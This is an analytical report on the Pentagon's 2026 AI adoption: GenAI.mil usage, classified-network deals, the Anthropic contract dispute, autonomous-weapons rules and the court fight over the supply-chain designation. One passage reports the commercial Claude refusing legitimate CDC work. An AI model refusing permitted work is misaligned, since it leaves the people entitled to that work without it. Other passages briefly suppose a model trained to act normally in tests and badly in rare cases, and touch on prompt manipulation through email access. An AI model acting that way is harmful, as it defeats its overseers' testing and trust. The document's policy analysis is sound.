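GenAI.mil had 1.1 million users by early February 2026 and 1.3 million by 1 May. *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) reported close to 1.7 million at the start of July, and the Department of War still gave the figure as 1.7 million when it launched Grok two months later. These figures include everyone who has ever used the platform, so they cannot fall. The count barely changed in July and August, which suggests that most people willing to try Gemini had already done so.

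Regular use is much lower. James Mazol, a deputy under secretary, estimated on 22 September that about 500,000 people used generative AI nearly every day (Harper 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). That is roughly 30% of those who had tried the platform and a sixth of the department's three million personnel. In June, Emil Michael said 1.5 million people were using AI every day, three times Mazol's estimate. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that same number as the platform's total users at the time, so Michael probably mistook people who had ever logged in for daily users.

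Within two days of Mazol's remarks, Graham reported more than two million users in a single week. Graham's figure and Mazol's cannot both be right if they cover the same period and count people in the same way. Mazol may have been repeating the summer's total while ChatGPT and Grok were gaining several hundred thousand new users.

Officials' counts of agents are even less consistent. One official claimed 100,000 in April, and a press release on 1 May gave the number as "hundreds of thousands". It is unclear what counted as an agent in either case, so neither figure is much use for judging the platform.

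### Training and complaints

The launch of GenAI.mil included free training, according to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025), and the site linked to an online course. But a week later, users told DefenseScoop they had seen no formal training or comprehensive guide, only a ban on uploading personal data. A senior enlisted leader in the Air Force refused to use the platform until someone told him which tasks it was for.

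Gemini drew on web content by default, though users could switch the feature off. The Pentagon advertised web search as a way to reduce hallucinations, the false statements that language models sometimes present as fact. A defence official called the default "catastrophic for accuracy in any context" and added that the average user would not know to look for the setting. It is a poor default for someone drafting a document that should rest only on official sources, although web search probably does help with general questions.

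The department's GenAI.mil Task Force now helps units such as the 82nd Airborne Division fit the tools into their work (Collins, 2026, *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation*). In July, its members taught sailors in Hawaii to build agents. Staff can also take free live or recorded training on each of the three chatbots (Lopez, *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*).

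Other complaints concern what the platform cannot do. The official who told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home matched four hours on government systems blamed three gaps in GenAI.mil:

- It had no API access. An API, or application programming interface, lets other software send requests to a model directly.
- The official could not build agents.
- The official could not use it inside an email inbox.

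This is one person's estimate, and it compares different models as well as different features. The sailors' training also shows that at least some staff could build agents. But the complaint is plausible, because a model that can reach a user's files and email saves a lot of copying and pasting. The same connections would also let an attacker who manipulated the model reach those files, which is a security reason to add them slowly.

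By contrast, another official at the same conference used AI wherever possible and required staff to run all work through it at least once before bringing it in.

### The classified-network agreements of May 2026

The Pentagon's 1 May 2026 agreements with eight companies cover networks at levels 6 and 7. SpaceX, OpenAI, Google and Reflection develop models. Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle operate large clouds, and Nvidia supplies the chips that most frontier models run on.

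The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* said that the eight companies "will provide resources to deploy" their products at both levels. It gave no date and did not say that any of the products already had security approval, though headlines described the companies as cleared. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some companies were on contract while others were still settling the details. DefenseScoop asked for more information on the day of the announcement and got no reply, according to its article *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026).

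At least two of the eight had models in classified use by September. Michael said then that people using Maven had tried newer versions of ChatGPT and liked them better than Claude, and had found Grok much faster than both. But Mazol still described the spread of frontier models to secret and top secret networks as yet to happen. The Pentagon has not published which models it has approved for which level.

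Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon adviser now at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, called the agreements "long overdue". But she thought they would have little effect at scale until the department trained its staff to resist automation bias, the habit of relying too much on machines. She argued that access to several models could help, because people who compare answers soon notice that the systems differ.

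### From award to general use

The Pentagon announced OpenAI's prototype award on 16 June 2025 and expected the work to finish in July 2026, according to RTHK's *OpenAI wins US$200mn US defence contract* (2025). ChatGPT Mil became generally available on 31 August 2026:

- From the award to the announcement of ChatGPT for GenAI.mil on 9 February 2026: 238 days
- From that announcement to general availability: 203 days
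- Total: 238 + 203 = 441 days, or about 14 and a half months

More than half of this time passed before work on the military version began in February. The award was for prototypes in general, and GenAI.mil did not exist until December 2025. The 203 days are therefore a better guide to how long it takes to build, secure and open such a service. The other companies' waits varied widely.

| Supplier | Prototype award | Arrival on GenAI.mil | Days |
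|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 14 July 2025 | 9 December 2025 | 148 |
| xAI | 14 July 2025 | 31 August 2026 | 413 |
| OpenAI | 16 June 2025 | 31 August 2026 | 441 |
| Anthropic | 14 July 2025 | Never | – |

Google runs its own cloud business, which probably helped it move faster.

If the Pentagon had opened ChatGPT Mil in early July, as OpenAI had hoped, staff would have had a second chatbot about eight weeks sooner. But if the NSA had not finished looking for weaknesses by then, a single flaw could have exposed controlled information from hundreds of thousands of people at once. Tyler Saltsman, whose company EdgeRunner AI builds AI for the military, warns that users paste in planning details and internal emails to get better answers. Such details may be harmless individually but reveal a good deal about military plans in bulk. The danger would be greater for agents, which can act on what they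 read, and on classified networks, where each leaked document is likely to matter more.

Delay also creates security risks, because the longer approved tools lag behind public ones, the more tempting it is to use the public ones for government work. Before GenAI.mil, some troops had used only public chatbots for administrative work, and one official worried that government data had leaked into commercial models that way.

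The Pentagon could save time by checking a model separately from the cloud, login system and data storage rules it relies on. Those need not change when a supplier releases a new model, so officials could carry over their existing approvals and focus on testing the model. They could then open it to a few thousand users before offering it to three million.

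## Who decides what a purchased model may be used for

Security approval determines where a model may run and what data it may handle, but not what staff may ask it to do. Anthropic's usage policy used to set some of the limits on the Pentagon's use. From autumn 2025 the department insisted that the law should be the only limit, and by the end of February 2026 the two sides had fallen out over the last two restrictions on the company's list.

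### Where a supplier can put a limit

A supplier can train its model to refuse certain requests, run monitoring software around the model, or forbid certain uses in the contract.

Refusals learned in training are part of the weights, so they work wherever the model runs. They are also crude, because the model has only the prompt and its context, and cannot confirm that a person asking about nerve agents is an army doctor. It may therefore refuse someone with a good reason to ask, or answer a malicious user who rewords the question.

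Monitoring software usually relies on classifiers, smaller models that score prompts and replies for risk. The software's operator can choose whether a high score blocks the reply, alerts a person or is only logged. Adjusting a classifier is much easier than retraining a frontier model, but a supplier gains nothing from a classifier it cannot see or control.

Contracts can make distinctions that are hard for software to make. An intercepted email may look the same to a classifier whether its author lives in Tehran or Ohio, but a contract clause can treat the two cases differently. Such a clause depends on the customer's good faith and on the supplier finding out about any breach.

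The limits on Claude Gov's use depended mainly on the model's training and the contract, because its monitor could only record scores. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit". If an analyst had used Claude to search Americans' phone records in bulk, Anthropic would have learned of it only from a leak, a court case or the Pentagon. It could then have sued or declined to supply the next model, but the copy on the classified network would have kept working.

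### The disease-control case

In court, the government's lawyers repeatedly cited prompts that the commercial Claude had refused at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2025. The ruling does not describe the prompts, but the CDC has obvious reasons to ask about dangerous germs, and AI companies make their public models cautious on that subject.

Anthropic told the Pentagon by email that the problem was "almost resolved". The court found no evidence in the record that the agency considered the limits malicious or careless, or that it was unhappy with Anthropic's fix.

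An "any lawful use" term in the CDC's contract would not have prevented the refusals, because a contract term does not by itself change how a model responds. The agency needed a model set up for its work. The government still has a fair complaint, because public-health staff had to wait for a private company to fix the problem, and during an outbreak that delay could lead to deaths.

### From a platform deal to an ultimatum

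The dispute arose from talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted to replace Anthropic's restrictions with a term letting the department, its contractors and their subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions, but not those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

From 4 December, Emil Michael and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, traded draft contract language by email. The court's account gives their arguments but not the wording of the drafts. Amodei argued that Claude was not safe for either use. On 15 January he explained the company's proposed guardrails in detail, writing that they were based on its knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes" and that the company was not second-guessing how the department ran its operations. He offered more than once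 to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Michael asked Anthropic to trust the department and its principle of "all lawful use cases".

Anthropic's offer of flexibility made the dispute worse. According to Michael, the company's leaders told him on 4 December that the Pentagon could call them in real time to request an exception to one of its limits. He later described this as a demand for an "approval role in the operational decision chain". The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say over operations beyond its usage policy. But Michael's alarm is easy to understand, since a commander with minutes to act cannot wait for a company's answer.

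On 9 January 2026 Hegseth turned the demand on Anthropic into a general rule. Under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", his memorandum on AI strategy ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every department contract for AI services. After that, Michael could not exempt Anthropic without going against his boss's order.

The quarrel was also becoming public. In January Amodei published an essay calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies, and the press quoted Hegseth as rejecting models "that won't allow you to fight wars". They met on 24 February. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, told the court that Hegseth had praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but had said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. The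 government did not dispute her account.

He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would either designate the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to obtain Claude without the limits. The Act lets the government compel companies to serve national defence needs.

The Pentagon sent updated terms, but Anthropic said they made virtually no progress on either limit, according to the investor site Finviz. On 26 February, Amodei (2026) rejected the department's terms in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, though he affirmed his belief in using AI to defend democracies and noted that Anthropic had been the first frontier company on the government's classified networks. The government announced its ban the next day. Michael was still sending revised contract language on 4 March and thought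 the two sides were "very close", so the gap was probably narrower than the public statements suggested.

### What the rival suppliers accepted

OpenAI signed its agreement for classified networks on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline. The agreement allows the Pentagon to use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes", but OpenAI says the agreement also protects three red lines. *Inside OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal and the Three Red Lines on Military AI* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East) lists these as no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. CDO Magazine (2026) reports that intelligence agencies such as the NSA need a separate contract.

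Two of these limits sound just like Anthropic's, but they depend more on the government's own rules. Anthropic wanted limits that would hold even where the law allowed the use. OpenAI's bar on automated decisions covers those "requiring approval by a human decision-maker", according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Signs AI Deal with Pentagon, Secures 'Safety Stack' that Anthropic Couldn't*. If the government stopped requiring approval for some kind of decision, the bar would presumably no longer cover it. Biddle concludes that the wording ultimately allows any use the government considers legal.

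OpenAI calls its red lines more enforceable than Anthropic's because of how it delivers the models:

- The models run only in the cloud, never on "edge devices" such as a computer aboard a drone.
- OpenAI runs its own safety stack and can update the classifiers that check for breaches.
- OpenAI employees with security clearances stay involved.
- The Pentagon does not get a version without safety training.

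The first measure rules out a drone that carries the model on board and keeps choosing targets after losing its radio link, but it does not stop a model in a data centre from drawing up target lists or directing drones that are still connected. The second measure would be a real improvement on Claude Gov, whose monitor Anthropic could not see. In an internal message that later leaked, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's arrangement as "safety theater". He was a competitor who had just lost the customer, but the public cannot judge whether he was right while the contract's oversight section is redacted.

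Much less is public about Google and xAI. Their May 2026 agreements for classified networks allow any lawful operational use, but the Pentagon has not published the full text.

| Supplier | Uses allowed | Stated limits | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (its position in February 2026) | All lawful uses except two | Lethal autonomous warfare; mass surveillance of Americans | Contract only |
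| OpenAI (February 2026) | "All lawful purposes" | Autonomous weapons; mass domestic surveillance; high-stakes automated decisions | Contract, cloud-only delivery, own safety stack, cleared staff |
| Google (May 2026) | Any lawful operational use | Full text not public | Not public |
| xAI, as SpaceX (May 2026) | Any lawful operational use | Full text not public | Not public |

### The case against a supplier's veto

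The government's argument starts from accountability. Voters can remove a president, Congress can withhold money and courts can strike down an order, but none of them chose Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei accepts much of this, writing that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions". Some critics of military AI do too. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told Biddle that she found it worrying for corporations to make decisions in warfare that are the duty of states.

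Even a government with no plans for mass surveillance could reasonably refuse a clause forbidding it, for practical reasons. The Pentagon buys several companies' models and would struggle to train three million people on a different list of forbidden uses for each. Terms like "mass surveillance" also need interpreting. The company's lawyers and the government's might disagree about whether a large counter-terrorism search qualifies, and might only find out halfway through the search.

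Even so, Anthropic had less than a veto. It could not block a single prompt on the classified network, and it had offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. Hegseth said he had many others to choose from, and a company cannot prevent work it turns down if its rivals are willing to do it.

The argument is stronger where a supplier is hard to replace. If the few companies that make frontier models all kept the same limit, together they would decide what the military could do with the technology. A government would then have good reason to seek powers over them or build its own model.

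Accountability also depends on what outsiders can see. Congress can question officials only about the uses of AI it knows of, and the Pentagon has kept most of its contract terms from the public.

### The case for a supplier's limits

Anthropic's limit on weapons rests mainly on reliability. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake would be. He conceded that AI might someday be useful in fully autonomous weapons, according to The Deep View's *Anthropic defies Pentagon over AI guardrails* (2026). A limit based on reliability should lapse once the models are reliable enough.

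Whether Claude is reliable enough for a particular military use is a factual question that neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon can answer alone. Anthropic knows how the model behaved in training, while the Pentagon knows the missions and tests each new version itself. Anthropic said it based its judgement that Claude fell short on its own training and testing, but the court's account includes no error rates, so outsiders cannot tell by how much.

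Manufacturers often set limits on military equipment, such as an aircraft's maximum load, but a commander can exceed that load in an emergency and answer for it afterwards. Under Anthropic's clause, the equivalent decision would have been a breach of contract unless the company agreed to an exception. A clause that allowed emergency use and required the Pentagon to report it afterwards might have met the government's objection, and Anthropic would still have learned how its model performed.

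Anthropic defended the surveillance limit on different grounds, arguing that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible" in watching Americans and that existing law was not written for this. When people had to read and connect records by hand, there were too few analysts to scrutinize most of the public. The company also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, which is again a concern about reliability.

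In principle, it is hard to dispute that Congress should update the law and that a company should not legislate through its contracts. But Congress may take years, and until it acts, a supplier must decide what it is willing to sell. Anthropic's refusal is harder to defend on practical grounds, because it protects few people if another supplier's model does the same work.

### Lawful surveillance and bought data

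An "any lawful use" term forbids only what is already illegal for the government, so its value as a safeguard depends on how much the law forbids. The largest gap in surveillance law concerns personal data that agencies buy.

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain records of a person's past movements from a phone company. Data brokers gather similar records from phone apps and sell them. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant for data it bought. The Pentagon's manual on intelligence activities treats information as publicly available if the public can buy it.

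Intelligence agencies need an authorised purpose to collect information about Americans, must limit how long they keep it, and may not monitor people solely for exercising rights such as free speech. In 2024 the Director of National Intelligence added safeguards for especially sensitive data that agencies buy, but did not generally require a warrant. The House of Representatives passed a bill that year to stop agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a court order to get, but the Senate did not pass it.

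An analyst could give a model a file of purchased location records and have it pick out the phones that were near a demonstration, find where each one is kept overnight, and match those addresses to names. If the only purpose is to watch protesters, the rules forbid it. If the analyst is looking for a foreign agent in the crowd, government lawyers may well approve, and the same search will also identify thousands of other people. A contractual ban on mass surveillance might prohibit the search altogether. If the contract has only an "any lawful use" term, the lawyers' decision is final unless a court or Congress learns of it.

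Agencies could do all this before language models existed, but it took skilled staff and a lot of time. A model that does such searches quickly and with few staff could make them routine without any change in the law.

### Lawful weapons and Directive 3000.09

American law has no general ban on autonomous weapons. The law of war applies to them as to any other weapon, so a commander may not, for example, aim them at civilians. The Department of Defense sets more specific rules in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which covers any weapon that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".

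Such a weapon must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that "appropriate" is a flexible term. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* interprets the standard to mean that people must be able to understand the system, intervene in it and override it. The directive does not require a person to approve each shot. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that when the Pentagon issued the current version, the official in charge told reporters it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

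The directive works mainly through two reviews by senior officials:

1. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve. They check, among other things, that the design allows for human judgement, that the weapon will stay within a set time and area, and that there are plans for testing.
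2. Before the military fields the weapon, the under secretary for acquisition takes the research chief's place. The three must confirm that testing covered realistic conditions, including an enemy's countermeasures, and that engineers can reprogram the system quickly if it misbehaves.

Michael pressed Anthropic to drop its limit on autonomous weapons, and as under secretary for research and engineering he also has a vote on whether new autonomous weapons go ahead.

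Some systems do not need these reviews. The directive does not apply to cyber operations, so it does not cover the NSA's reported plans for Mythos. Weapons that defend a base or a crewed ship against incoming missiles under an operator's supervision need no senior review. The deputy secretary can also waive the reviews for "urgent military need", although a section of the 2026 defence act, *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of waivers.

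The directive's most important exception for language models concerns semi-autonomous weapons. A system that finds targets, shows them to an operator and ranks them doesn't need senior review, provided the operator decides which ones to attack. Maven works this way. The directive would therefore not have required senior review of Claude's reported role in the Iran strikes, and Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare would probably not have covered it either. But an operator who must approve hundreds of suggested targets in a day may have little time to judge any of them.

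CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the software that links finding a target to striking it as a weapon system in its own right. That would put the reviews closer to where frontier models are used. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* prefers tighter definitions, because people use "autonomous weapon" for anything from a supervised missile battery to a machine that finds and attacks targets on its own. The same vagueness affected the February dispute, in which the two sides argued over a ban whose scope was unclear.

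Outsiders cannot easily tell how well the Pentagon's reviews of lethal autonomous weapons work. A Pentagon spokesperson would not discuss the process for any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

The directive is also only a policy, so the Pentagon can rewrite it without Congress. OpenAI's contract cites the version dated 25 January 2023. If that date fixes the standard, the contract's requirements would stay the same even if the Pentagon later loosened the directive. But the 2023 version does not ban any weapon, so the contract would preserve little more than a requirement for careful testing.

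### The June 2026 memorandum

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, ordered a new version of the directive. The Pentagon had 90 days, until 3 September, to update it and must then review it every year. A week after the order, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth about the risk that a rushed update would shorten testing or weaken human judgement over the use of force.

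By early December there was no public report that the Pentagon had issued the update. Meanwhile, Hegseth was setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together the military's scattered drone programmes, with an initial capability due by 1 October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports near-term deadlines for a commander, career fields for robotics and talks with Congress, but not for the directive.

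NSPM-11 also requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Claude on a classified network already came close to meeting this standard, since Anthropic could not access the model there. OpenAI's arrangement looks harder to reconcile with the rule, because if the company runs classifiers that can block requests, it can prevent some uses. The arrangement may still comply if OpenAI's software only reports breaches, or if the government approves what it blocks, but the public parts of the contract do not show whether either is the case.

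NSPM-11 directs agencies to end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies. It also covers subcontractors, so it could apply to a model built into another company's software. An agency can terminate for default, which treats the supplier as having broken the contract, or for convenience, which requires no fault. If national security requires keeping the supplier, the agency's head can grant a waiver of up to a year and must report it to two of the president's assistants within 30 days.

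It is unclear whether a supplier's usage policy would count as such conduct. A written limit alone does not enable the company to block anything, and one refusal to sign is hardly a repeated pattern. But the memorandum does not define "pattern", and an agency that wanted to drop a supplier could cite several rounds of failed negotiations. The uncertainty alone may discourage companies from asking for limits.

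The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the memorandum as a way to give American forces the best AI while preserving clear lines of accountability. The memorandum forbids unlawful surveillance and makes commanders and agency heads responsible for protecting civil liberties. The privacy group EPIC calls its references to rights and privacy "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). The disagreement is again about what counts as "unlawful", since the memorandum doesn't change the law on bought data.

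The termination order covers national security systems in any agency, including civilian departments such as Energy, but not ordinary office software. For civilian purchases, GSA drafted a comparable clause in March 2026 that would require AI suppliers in its catalogue to allow any lawful government use. It would extend the Pentagon's position to agencies with very different work, such as the CDC.

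NSPM-11 also rescinded President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security and its associated guidance, which had forbidden uses such as removing humans from decisions to use nuclear weapons. Some members of Congress want to put limits of this kind into law, where a president or defence secretary could not remove them alone. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes a Senate bill that would restrict the use of AI in nuclear decisions, in tracking protected groups and in planning attacks. The U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026) would require human judgement in the use of autonomous weapons. A Senate committee has approved a similar requirement in its draft of the 2027 defence act, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Human Authority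 Over Autonomous Weapons Act* (2026) also covers "artificial intelligence-enabled" systems, so it could apply to targeting software like Maven as well as to weapons.

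## Banning a supplier as a supply-chain risk

A customer that cannot agree terms with a supplier normally buys from someone else. In March 2026 the Pentagon went further and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws that protect government systems from tampering. A district court in California ruled in August that the designation under one law was unlawful, but in September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other. Anthropic has asked for a rehearing, but for now the Pentagon can exclude a supplier because of the limits in its contract.

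### The two laws

Congress passed the older law, 10 U.S.C. 3252, in 2011, after a foreign intelligence service got into the Pentagon's classified networks with malware on a USB drive, according to Lawfare. It covers information technology for national security systems, such as those that gather intelligence, direct forces or form part of a weapon. It defines supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted ..." such a system.

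The newer law, 41 U.S.C. 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Its definition covers the risk that "any person" may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product to spy through it, disrupt it or deny its use. The definitions are similar, but "any person" is broader than the older law's "an adversary", and "manipulate" is arguably broader than its "subvert".

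| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | The defence secretary and a few other officials | The head of any executive agency |
| Purchases covered | Information technology for national security systems | Information technology more broadly |
| Advice required | Consultation with procurement officials; under Pentagon rules, a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence | Joint recommendation from the agency's chief acquisition and chief information officers |
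| Supplier's right to reply beforehand | None in the statute | Notice and 30 days to respond, except in urgent cases |
| Written finding | Exclusion is necessary for national security, and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | The same |
| Congress | Notice to committees | Notice to committees |
| Court | Federal district court | D.C. Circuit, within 60 days of notice |

Both laws affect contractors as well as the excluded supplier. Under section 3252, the Pentagon can direct a contractor to leave out a supplier's products, or can refuse consent for a subcontract, according to the law firm Venable's guide, *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026). Neither law lets the Pentagon forbid a contractor to use those products in unrelated business.

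Section 3252 also restricts court review when the government limits disclosure of its decision. Lawfare identified several ways around that restriction. The restriction did not stop the California court from hearing the case, and the government put its whole record on the public docket.

### Other powers the government had or claimed

The Pentagon could have stopped buying Claude without banning it. It can choose a different supplier for the next contract and end most existing contracts without proving fault. In Lawfare's words, the government "doesn't need extraordinary powers to break up with a vendor." If a company has behaved badly, an agency can also debar it from federal contracts, but the ordinary rules give the company notice and a chance to respond.

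The government's lawyers replied that these powers would not address Anthropic's role as a subcontractor. This matters in practice because many Pentagon users reached Claude through other companies' software. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California answered that ordinary rules already stop contractors from giving debarred firms subcontracts above $45,000. But those rules exempt commercial off-the-shelf products, which could well include a standard Claude licence. The Pentagon's better alternative was to ban Claude in its contracts with the software companies, though it would have had to amend many of those contracts.

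President Trump's order was much broader than either statute. On 27 February, 73 minutes before Hegseth's deadline for Anthropic expired, Trump wrote on Truth Social that "EVERY Federal Agency" must immediately stop using the company's technology. He allowed six months for agencies such as the Pentagon to phase it out and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help. The order reached agencies with no military role. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude, the housing finance regulator stopped using it, and on 28 February the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to authorise it.

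A little over an hour after Trump's post, Hegseth wrote on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic. He added that, effective immediately, no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". As written, this would have stopped a firm that sold boots to the Army from using Claude to answer customer emails. The government later conceded that no statute authorised this part of his order.

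Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to obtain Claude without its limits, but he never did so. The Act lets the government put its orders ahead of other customers', but it is less clear whether the government can use the Act to make a company supply a product on terms the company has never offered.

Lin thought the threat contradicted the designation, since a company cannot easily be both essential to national security and a danger to it. The two are easier to reconcile if the Pentagon was worried about depending on a product with limits, because it could remove either the limits or the product. But if the Pentagon feared sabotage, they are much harder to reconcile, because a company forced to supply a model has more reason to tamper with it.

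### Michael's four pages

The formal designation was based on a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, dated the Monday after Hegseth's post. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if it thought the Pentagon had crossed one of the company's limits. He wrote that the department would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party".

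He also said the risk grew when Anthropic insisted on limits beyond the law, and again when, as he saw it, the company asked for a role in approving operations. It grew further, he said, as Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press, and finally when its leadership questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. That last point refers to a remark an unnamed Anthropic executive made to a software vendor. The record does not show whether the executive doubted Claude's ability to do the work or objected morally. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

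On 17 March Michael told the court it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he no longer mentioned that risk and discussed only the risk from future versions of the model. By then Anthropic had explained that it could not reach a model on the government's network, and the government had offered no evidence that it could.

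The concern about future versions is more serious. A company could train a model to behave normally in tests and badly in some rare situation, and the Pentagon might not find the fault by sampling prompts. But any AI company could do this, and the Pentagon decides when to install a new model. The government singled out Anthropic because it no longer trusted the company.

### The injunction and the refused stay

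Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March because challenges under the two statutes go to different courts. On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction that suspended the president's order, Hegseth's order and the section 3252 designation. She called the president's order "a permanent debarment with absolutely no pre- or post-deprivation process", as quoted in Chambers' *The Department's War with Anthropic*. The Pentagon remained free to use another supplier, and the injunction could not affect the section 4713 designation, which was before the D.C. Circuit.

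On 2 April the government appealed the injunction to the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, but did not ask for an emergency stay. Both sides later agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit for an emergency stay to suspend the section 4713 designation while the case continued. On 8 April, Judges Henderson, Katsas and Rao denied the stay, but the court agreed to hear the case quickly (D.C. Circuit, 2026). The court said that Anthropic's refusal had prompted the designation, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

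The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage the Pentagon's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They were deciding who should bear the harm of waiting, so the ruling did not commit any of the three to a view of the statute. Henderson later dissented in Anthropic's favour.

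MeriTalk reported that Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called the order a "resounding victory for military readiness". The order meant that Anthropic was still excluded from Pentagon contracts but could work with other agencies.

### Judge Lin's judgment of 27 August

Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's actions would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that its speech was a substantial motive for those actions. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech.

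The government argued that it would have assessed the same risk if Anthropic had refused its terms in private. It noted that Amodei had talked publicly about AI safety for years, and that the Pentagon acted only after he refused the contract. It also pointed out that negotiations had continued after his public statements.

Lin was not persuaded. Anthropic's two limits had been in place for two years while the Pentagon gave the company security approvals and praised Claude. Hegseth attacked the company's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his post, and Michael counted its conduct in the press as part of the risk in his memorandum. Lin concluded that officials had made a public example of Anthropic while privately pursuing a deal with it.

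The timing alone cannot show whether the government was reacting to Amodei's refusal of the contract or to his criticism of its position, because he did both in the same statement. The wording of Hegseth's post and Michael's memorandum is better evidence. Michael's account of a growing risk would have been easier to defend if he had not mentioned the press.

Lin assessed the fairness of the process under the Fifth Amendment, which generally requires the government to hear an objection before taking away a legal right. She relied partly on a D.C. Circuit ruling from nine days earlier, which held that the government should have given Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, notice and a chance to respond before labelling it a "Chinese military company". Anthropic had learned the factual basis for its designation only after suing. A chance to reply beforehand might have made a difference, because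 the company could have corrected Michael's belief that it controlled the deployed model.

Lin also held that Anthropic did not fit section 3252's definition of a risk. She read the law as aimed at "covert acts or hacks, not overt, public positions regarding contract terms". The government had found no sign that Anthropic had tried to interfere with an operation or planned to. In her view, asking questions or being stubborn in negotiations does not make a supplier an adversary.

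The Pentagon had also skipped steps:

- Michael wrote the risk assessment while he was negotiating with Anthropic. The department's rules assign that job to the under secretary for intelligence.
- Hegseth stated that no less intrusive measure was available, but the record did not show that anyone had considered one.
- His six letters to congressional committees left out the discussion of alternatives that the law requires.

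The government called these errors harmless. Lin disagreed, since a proper assessment might have changed the decision.

She accepted that courts owe the government deference on national security, but she found no reason in the record to suspect sabotage, and even "maximum deference" could not make up for that. She also thought the designation was a pretext, citing Michael's "very close" email of 4 March, sent the day after Hegseth formally found the company a risk.

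Lin held that Anthropic was entitled to a permanent injunction and to have the section 3252 designation set aside, and she refused the government's request for a seven-day delay. She rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, because the company had given too little argument for it. She also accepted that several agencies, including NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs, had taken only interim steps to comply with the president's order, though this did not clear them of the constitutional violations.

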